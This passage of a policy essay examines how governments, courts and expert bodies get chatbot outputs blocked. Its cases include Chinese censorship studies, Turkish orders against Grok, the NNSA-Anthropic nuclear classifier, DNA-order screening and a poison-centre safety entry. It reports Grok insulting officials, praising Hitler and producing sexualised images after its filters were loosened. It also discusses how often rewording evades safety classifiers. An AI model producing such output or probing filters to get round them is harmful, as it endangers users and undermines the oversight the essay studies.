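It is harder to tell how much the government's rules contribute. *R1dacted* (2025) tested another Chinese model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, on 10,030 prompts from its study of censorship in DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, mostly about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. The two Chinese companies had evidently made very different choices.

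Both of those DeepSeek studies also came before the current standard took effect, although the government's standards committee had published similar guidance in February 2024. No study here compares the same model with and without the rules. Refusals also have causes other than the rules. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about others, but some of the responses it counted as refusals only stated that the model had no information about the person. It also found very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT.

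### Orders against Grok

On July 9, 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of the output of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The authorities said Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, religious values and Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. It was the country's first ban on content from an AI tool, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) identifies the court as Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace.

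bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that the Turkish court's order covered 50 posts from Grok's account on X. Grok answers people publicly on X, so each of these insults had its own URL, and the court could treat it like any other post. Blocking the 50 posts did not stop Grok from producing the same insults in new posts or private chats.

Prosecutors also obtained an order against Grok, but nobody carried it out. bianet noted at the time that it was unclear whether Grok could be blocked in Turkey without blocking X. In September 2025 a court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account to protect national security and public order. Nazli (2025) reported in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* that the account was still accessible from Turkey, and bianet confirmed that X had not enforced the order.

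xAI did make Grok more restrained. Grok's insults had followed a temporary change to its filters that removed restrictions on politically sensitive topics, and the company later reversed the change. But people in many countries were complaining about Grok that week, partly because it had praised Hitler, so the Turkish court can't take all the credit.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real people. X restricted Grok's ability to edit such pictures, and both countries later restored access. The governments blocked the whole product until the company changed its own filter, rather than specifying a list of outputs. This affected people who had only used Grok for homework, but it got a much broader result than Turkey's 50 posts.

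American states have used legislation and lawsuits. Minnesota passed a law against "nudify" apps, and xAI sued to block it. The judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) shows little sympathy for the company or the apps but argues that the law is too broad.

In November two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) summarises the main claim by the two states, Virginia and Oregon, as inadequate safeguards. These are still allegations, and no court has yet ordered xAI to block anything as a result of the lawsuits.

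### When a US official only asks

Suppose a state attorney general's office emails a developer, asking it to stop its chatbot from saying that the governor took money from a mining company. If the claim is false, the governor could send evidence through the ordinary complaint form. The email is different because the attorney general's office can investigate the developer. Under the First Amendment, officials may try to persuade a company to suppress speech but may not coerce it. Three Supreme Court cases address how to tell the difference and who can sue.

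#### Bantam Books v. Sullivan

A Rhode Island commission set up to protect young people from unsuitable reading sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable. It reminded them that it could recommend prosecution and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done about the listed books. One wholesaler stopped supplying them, although no court had found them obscene. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, even though the commission had no power to prosecute.

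A commission that sent AI developers lists of objectionable answers in the same way would have the same problem. A court would consider the context of the attorney general's email. If the office sends a single message and makes clear that the developer may refuse, the request is probably lawful. Regular lists, follow-up calls from investigators and reminders of the office's powers would make it look much more like Rhode Island's scheme, even if every message were polite.

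#### NRA v. Vullo

Maria Vullo was New York's chief insurance regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. The question is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action intended to punish or suppress speech. The justices considered four factors:

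- the official's wording and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the company;
- whether the company perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

The attorney general's regulatory power over the developer counts against the email, whatever its wording. If the email also mentions an open investigation into the developer's privacy practices, it is probably coercive. An offer to drop that investigation would probably be coercive too, since Vullo's alleged offer was also one of leniency. The same request from the state's parks department, which has no power over the developer, would be much easier to defend.

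A plaintiff who wins the argument may still not receive damages. After the case returned to the appeals court, that court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

#### Murthy v. Missouri

Two states and five social media users said that the White House and federal agencies had pressured platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their request for an injunction, six to three, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The users had not shown that a particular official had caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, or was likely to do so again. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating these subjects, and some had started before the officials contacted them.

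A chatbot user would find this even harder, because she may not know that an entry exists, let alone that the attorney general asked for it. If she finds out, she has an advantage over the users in *Murthy* because the entry is still blocking her answers. But the developer can reply that it doubted the claim anyway and would keep the entry whatever the court told the attorney general.

The Court also rejected a general right to sue over other people's censored posts, and required a listener to have a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". A chatbot's answer has no human speaker behind it, and courts have not settled whether asking the chatbot a question creates the necessary connection.

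The developer could sue much more easily, but might prefer to add one entry and stay on good terms with the state. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued after the wholesaler had given in. A developer that wants to protect its users could keep every official request, with the date of any entry that followed, and let an outside auditor read the file. It should also put official requests through the same review as everyone else's, so that the attorney general has to supply evidence about the mining company.

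### The EU's database of indicators

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that would create an agency called the EU Centre. The Centre would keep a list of web addresses and databases of "indicators", including hashes, that help online services find known abuse images, new ones, and adults grooming children. The rules would apply to services that host files or carry messages, so they wouldn't directly add entries to a chatbot's block list. They are still a useful example because they try to set out in detail who may approve entries on a government list.

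Nobody at the Centre could add an indicator on their own initiative. It could only create one from material that a national authority had already identified as illegal. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the competing versions of that rule:

- **The Commission** would accept material identified by a country's coordinating authority for the regulation, a court or another independent authority.
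- **The European Parliament** would add judicial validation.
- **The Council**, which represents the member governments, would drop the word "independent" and accept other "competent" authorities.

The wording matters because a competent authority might be the police. By June the Parliament was open to the Council's approach, with adequate judicial oversight, if the coordinating authorities submitted the material and the law contained extra safeguards. But the Parliament still wanted those authorities to be functionally independent, and the governments refused, according to a note from the Council of the EU. A judge would add little to a trained police officer's assessment of a photograph of a young child being abused. A judge is more useful when the person's age is unclear or when the police have an interest in the answer.

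Negotiators have also agreed that the Centre must keep a record of how each indicator was added for as long as the indicator exists. This avoids GIFCT's problem of hashes that remain after the evidence for them is gone. The Centre must then delete the record, which will make old mistakes harder to study. The Council of the EU also recorded a provisional agreement that orders to block web pages must be based on verified material.

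#### Where the proposal stands

The regulation is not yet law. Negotiators hoped to finish on December 8, 2026, but six days earlier Reuter (2026) wrote in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that this was far from certain.

The main dispute is over how services would search private messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes a leaked German cable in which at least nine governments support letting companies search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming. According to the cable, the Parliament wants searches only of specific users, with prior approval, and only for known material. Rudl (2026) writes in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that a judge would have to give the approval. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a meeting in late September had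 already ended without agreement on private chats.

Campaigners on both sides lobbied hard in the final week. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government, which is chairing the Council, that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators agreed "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, and Breyer (2026) publicised it in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The German bar association warned that a new Irish proposal would remove explicit protection for encrypted messages. Its president said that mass surveillance is incompatible with the rule of law even when companies carry it out voluntarily.

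Even if the negotiators agree, the database may be years away. The Council of the EU recorded in May that the Parliament wanted the rules on the Centre to apply nine months after the regulation enters into force, while the Council wanted 48 months for the database.

### Whether a list built for one purpose will serve others

Critics of government lists often predict that officials will start with material everyone hates and later add material they merely dislike. In Britain, for example, the internet provider BT had built a system called Cleanfeed to block the child abuse pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list. In 2011 film studios persuaded an English court to order BT to use it against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge thought the order would cost BT little because the system already existed.

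Turkey's 2007 internet law went further, allowing blocks on insults to Atatürk as well as on child abuse, gambling and drug-related material. In 2015 parliament added national security and public order, which were the grounds for the 2025 order against Grok's account. Turkey blocked more than 300,000 web addresses in 2024.

Some lists have stayed narrow. The outside audit of NCMEC's list of abuse images found very few bad entries, and none of the moderators' objections was political. NCMEC works from a fairly precise legal definition, whereas the phrase "harming the national image" in China's standard could describe almost any criticism. A legislature could still pass a new law to broaden a precise definition, but the change would be visible.

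Temporary powers can also end. The EU first allowed messaging companies to search voluntarily for abuse material in 2021, as an interim measure, and extended the permission in 2024. In March 2026 the Parliament voted against another extension, and the permission lapsed on April 3. Supporters of the searches revived it in July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), and eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* notes that the Council wants to make it permanent. The revival gave companies more time to search without widening what they could search for, and elected representatives had let the permission lapse for more than three months, though critics can fairly say that the "temporary" measure has lasted a long time.

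One argument for letting governments decide is that companies already do so without asking voters. OpenAI put Zittrain's name on its list after a spot check, and xAI loosened and then tightened Grok's political filters. Minnesota's legislators had to pass their law in public, voters can replace them, and xAI could challenge the law in court. Nobody had an equivalent way to challenge OpenAI's list. A company may also be too lenient when a harmful feature is popular, which is roughly what Virginia and Oregon accuse xAI of.

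This argument is strong for general rules, such as a ban on fake sexual images of real people, but much weaker for individual entries about politics. Turkey's president and parliament are elected too, and the order against Grok protected the president from insults. An elected government has the authority to make laws, but it also has a motive to hide criticism before the next election. That motive is the best reason to give courts the final say over such entries, as the Manila Principles propose. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule would also make it harder for one government to act alone. When a government helps developers build filters for weapons knowledge, its claim to a role rests more on its expertise than on having been elected.

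Language models make filters easier to repurpose than BT's Cleanfeed was. Cleanfeed could block another website, but it couldn't detect opinions. A filter that uses a language model to check answers against a written rule can detect an opinion as soon as somebody adds a sentence to the rule, and the engineers who built it to protect people like Hood wouldn't need to change anything else.

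## Using the same machinery for safety hazards

A safety entry protects the public rather than the registrant's own rights. A toxicologist who finds a chatbot giving dangerous first-aid advice wants one, and a weapons scientist might want one to stop a model from explaining a particular design step. The toxicologist can send only the advice and the reasons it is wrong, whereas a studio that wants to keep its character out of a video generator can send pictures and proof of ownership.

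Nobody owns a hazard, so a passport or copyright certificate doesn't help the operator decide who may register one. The operator has to judge the registrant's expertise instead, and experts sometimes disagree. There is also no owner who can license the forbidden output, the way Disney licensed its characters to OpenAI.

Misses also do more harm when the forbidden output is a safety hazard. A filter that stops 95% of requests for a song prevents most of the songwriter's loss, but someone who gets a weapons design step on the twentieth attempt can keep it and pass it on.

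An entry for a safety hazard may be dangerous to write down, because a precise description of a step in making a weapon is the information the entry is meant to keep from spreading. A novelist, by contrast, can safely give a developer the passage she wants blocked.

Finally, a safety filter has to recognise what a text means. The filter for the false accusation against Dervla Quennington had to do this too, but it could start by searching for her name. A question about weapons may contain no such keyword, and the same answer may help one user with coursework and another with making a weapon.

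### The nuclear classifier

The closest thing to a registered hazard in a deployed chatbot comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. That environment let the agency's experts attack the model without telling Anthropic what they knew.

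After a year of testing, the two sides built a classifier for conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic describes the work as follows:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
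3. Starting from the NNSA's example prompts, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

Because the prompts were artificial, the agency didn't have to disclose secrets and the company didn't have to disclose users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300.

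The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since it missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts but mislabeled only 3.8% of all prompts, about 73% of the prompts must have been about weapons. If there were about 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts gives 95% confidence only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 4%.

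If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tried ten wordings would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts aren't independent, and the model may refuse a question that the classifier misses. A developer can also investigate an account after the first flag.

Anthropic deployed the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic, where it raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running.

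The NNSA could not compel Anthropic to block anything. It supplied expertise, and the company decided what to build and where to use it. Anthropic describes a tool that monitors conversations, but not necessarily one that cuts off answers. The company also promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could choose to copy it.

An unrelated dispute can also disrupt a partnership like this. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS News, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications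 for NNSA*, 2026). It is unclear how this will affect the nuclear work. Anthropic lists the classifier's development among its past projects with the department, so the filter could presumably keep running without the agency. But somebody with access to the secrets would have to judge whether the indicators still suit newer models.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many companies that make custom DNA for laboratories check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) write in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that an industry consortium voluntarily monitors about 80% of global production. They also describe SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation that automates the check.

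Governments supply the core of SecureDNA's list, which includes the toxins and pathogens under American, Chinese and EU export controls and those listed by the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate such controls. The system's scientists added viruses that researchers have described as potential causes of a pandemic, and all known viruses that spread between people or make them ill. Each entry has a regional tag so the system can apply local law.

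The design also lets a scientist add a newly discovered threat without revealing it to the system's operators. Every entry in the 2024 prototype was a publicly known hazard, so this feature was untested in practice. This secrecy would help keep a dangerous discovery from leaking, but it would also make a mistaken entry very hard to find.

#### Searching a list that nobody can read

SecureDNA cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and compares scrambled versions of them with a scrambled list. The small numbers from the proof of absence for hidden image lists can illustrate this too. Suppose the dangerous pieces have the hashes 2, 3 and 8, which the secret number 7 again turns into the scrambled list 13, 2, 12. This time separate key servers hold the secret number, and the search works like this:

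1. A DNA manufacturer receives an order containing a piece with the hash 8.
2. It disguises the hash with a secret number of its own, 3. Raising 8 to the power of 3 and dividing by 23 leaves 6, which it sends to the key servers.
3. The key servers raise 6 to the power of 7, divide by 23 and return the remainder, 3. They never see the 8.
4. The manufacturer removes its disguise by raising 3 to the power of 15, which cancels out the earlier power of 3. Dividing by 23 leaves 12.
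5. It sends 12 to the database server, which finds that number on the scrambled list. The manufacturer refuses the order.

The customer's order and the contents of the list stay hidden from the database server. The manufacturer learns only whether the order matched. The key servers limit how many pieces anyone can check, so an outsider can't reconstruct the list by trying every possible sequence. In the full design, several servers each hold part of the secret number, and breaking into one of them reveals nothing.

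#### Errors and exemptions

A gene can change slightly and still do the same job, much as a sentence can be reworded and keep its meaning. SecureDNA predicts many of these variants and adds them to its list, so exact matching can catch them, but nobody could list every English description of a weapons step in advance. Even for DNA, Baum and colleagues expect AI-designed proteins to gradually weaken the method, because they can perform a familiar function with an unfamiliar sequence.

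The researchers tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that customers had ordered, and it would have refused about 0.4% of them. Every refused gene was closely related to the listed hazard it matched, so none was a random false alarm. This was partly because the developers had removed listed pieces that also occur in harmless organisms, just as a text filter might ignore common phrases.

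Many of those customers probably had good reasons for their orders. A laboratory working on a poultry vaccine may need DNA from bird flu, so SecureDNA accepts exemption tokens. The biosafety officer approves the hazards the laboratory may work with, and a researcher attaches the token to the order and proves their identity with a physical security key. When the system lets such an order through, it notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers. Unlike an entry for a film character, a chatbot's safety entry might need a similar exemption, so that the vaccine laboratory could get answers that a stranger could not.

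#### The rules on screening

A sequence added by a scientist is binding only on manufacturers that use the system, and the law does not require all manufacturers to screen. Under a 2024 US framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a planned biotechnology law.

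*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) reports some security weaknesses in the software, but a more basic problem is that a malicious customer can go to a laboratory that doesn't screen. The foundation's long-term strategy is therefore to push for a legal mandate for screening. Chatbots have the same gap, because a competing chatbot can still answer a question that one chatbot's list blocks. That helps users when the entry on the list is false, but it defeats the list's purpose when the entry describes a real weapon.

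### Routes open to civil society

Charities, universities and medical bodies have no equivalent of the NNSA's access. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), someone who finds a dangerous flaw usually emails the developer and hears nothing more, or complains on social media.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 researchers for reporting flaws in AI systems. An outsider would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names the policy it violates. For a bad output, the report should also state how often relevant prompts produce it. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

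A Disclosure Coordination Center would then send the report to every company likely to be affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in similar ones. It could also delay publication while developers fix a sensitive problem. This is the nearest civil-society equivalent of a shared registry, and it would save a small charity from contacting a dozen companies. The Center would route reports and help negotiate deadlines, but the developer would choose the remedy, and the reporter could only suggest a block. The developer's discretion may be an advantage where retraining would fix a whole family of errors and a block would catch only one. In April 2025 the team was still planning a prototype website and discussing a pilot of the Center.

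#### Policies that a classifier can read

An outsider can also write the rule itself. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable models that read a written policy and a piece of text and decide whether the text breaks the policy. Changing an ordinary classifier's rule usually means retraining the classifier, but users of gpt-oss-safeguard only have to edit the policy.

A medical charity could therefore write a policy on dangerous first aid, test it on its own computers and publish it for any developer to use. Developers could try it the same afternoon, which makes it much more useful than a complaint, but the charity couldn't make them adopt it. OpenAI warned that its models may be too slow and expensive to check everything a large service produces, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. The method also requires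 a policy that is safe to publish, which rules out any that contain precise weapons knowledge.

#### Public input into a model's rules

Members of the public have helped write a model's general principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles, called a "constitution", and trained an experimental model on it. The public's constitution and Anthropic's own overlapped by about half. In tests, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

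The experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, had a small effect on a real product. Anthropic later added one of its principles, about disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. But the company chose which ideas to adopt, so the participants could only make suggestions. A vote is also better suited to deciding how cautious a chatbot should be about medicine than whether a particular dose is fatal, which most people can't judge.

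### The bills before Congress

None of the three main bills on frontier AI would give outsiders a power to block particular outputs, judging by the description that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government stop dangerous models. Their powers apply to whole models:

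- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, from July, included independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

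A regulator that can refuse to approve a model could still influence individual outputs. It might allow a release only once the model stops explaining a certain technique, and few companies would object. A safety standard could have a similar effect by requiring filters for a category of hazard. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but it is unclear whether that would cover bad advice to a user.

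*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government scientists and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be modelled on the official categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not a chatbot's mistake about first aid. An expert agency would define the danger, as the NNSA did, but its definition would have the force of a government standard.

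### A poison centre's submission

Suppose a poison centre takes two calls in a week from parents whose toddlers have swallowed drain cleaner. Both say that a chatbot told them to make the child vomit. Vomiting is dangerous because the drain cleaner burns the throat again on the way up. The centre's staff ask the chatbot about such accidents in 12 wordings, ten times each, and get the bad advice in nine of the 120 answers. They then ask the developer to add a safety entry.

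| Stage | What happens | Where the copyright model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The developer confirms that the centre is a recognised medical service. A second centre endorses the request. | It tests ownership, and nobody owns first-aid advice. |
| Proof | The centre sends the prompts, the bad answers, their frequency and published treatment guidance. Callers' records stay private. | It asks for a wronged owner. Here the evidence concerns a danger to strangers, and nobody should have to wait for an injury. |
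| Filter | A classifier reads answers about swallowed corrosives and looks for advice to cause vomiting. It replaces that advice with a warning and tells the user to call a poison centre or an ambulance. | Removing the output is enough to protect a song. A parent in an emergency needs a correct answer. |
| Appeal | A historian complains that the filter altered an account of Victorian medicine. Staff add an exception for historical descriptions. The block stays on meanwhile. | An unanswered dispute normally restores the material. Here that could restore deadly advice because a doctor was on holiday. |
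| Reporting | The developer publishes the entry, the number of answers it changed and the share of test prompts that still fail. Other developers can copy it. | Takedown reports mostly count removals. The centre needs to know about the misses. |

The developer should act on this request before it finishes checking. If a day of bad emergency advice is 200 times as harmful as a day of unnecessary warnings, blocking first causes less expected harm as long as the centre has more than a 1 in 201 chance of being right. Almost any plausible medical complaint would pass that threshold, including one from a company that wanted a chatbot to warn people away from a rival's medicine, so the admission check is very important. The temporary block should also be narrow, and it should expire quickly unless a toxicologist confirms it.

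Before the entry was added, 7.5% of the test answers were dangerous. If the developer runs 300 new tests with the filter on and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the remaining rate is below about 1% for prompts like those. A rare wording or another language could still get past the filter, so the centre should keep testing. The entry should also have a review date, because treatment guidance changes, but it shouldn't lapse merely because the centre forgot to renew it.

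The same centre might discover that the chatbot explains how to poison someone without leaving evidence. It could not publish that entry or send the details to every developer. It would need a secure contact at each company, broad indicators instead of a full description, and an auditor who could inspect the secret version. A user asking this question wants the harmful answer and will keep rewording the question to get it, whereas the parents would have been glad of the correction.

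### Arguments for and against a hazard registry

The main argument for a registry is that outsiders know things developers don't. The NNSA holds secrets that Anthropic's staff could not lawfully read, and a poison centre hears from people a chatbot has just misled. A small developer may employ no toxicologist, but it could install a tested entry. A registry with a duty to reply would also give outsiders some leverage. A poison centre has no right to demand a written answer about chatbot advice that could kill a child, although the music publishers suing Anthropic can demand one when its filters let song lyrics through.

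*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* adds an argument about incentives: companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. A registry would at least record any warnings they had received.

The alternative is a general duty to keep products reasonably safe, with the developer choosing the means. Developers can watch for suspicious behaviour across many conversations, which an outsider writing one entry can't do. They already act without a registry. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to misuse its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). The company's own account can't show how many attempts went unnoticed.

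A list may also encourage developers to add entries when training the model to be more accurate might prevent more harm. A chatbot with entries for 5,000 known medical errors can still make one that isn't listed. A company that had blocked everything on the list might argue in court that it had done enough. A shared list of forbidden outputs about weapons would also be worth stealing.

These objections are strongest for secret hazards, where the NNSA's approach of describing warning signs and checking the results seems safer than letting many bodies register exact items. The objections are weaker for errors like the drain-cleaner advice, because the entry contains nothing secret and anyone can test it. A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting the developer choose the remedy but requiring it to answer a recognised medical body within a few days, with reasons and new test results.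 A developer that preferred retraining to a filter could use the centre's 12 prompts to show that the retraining had worked.
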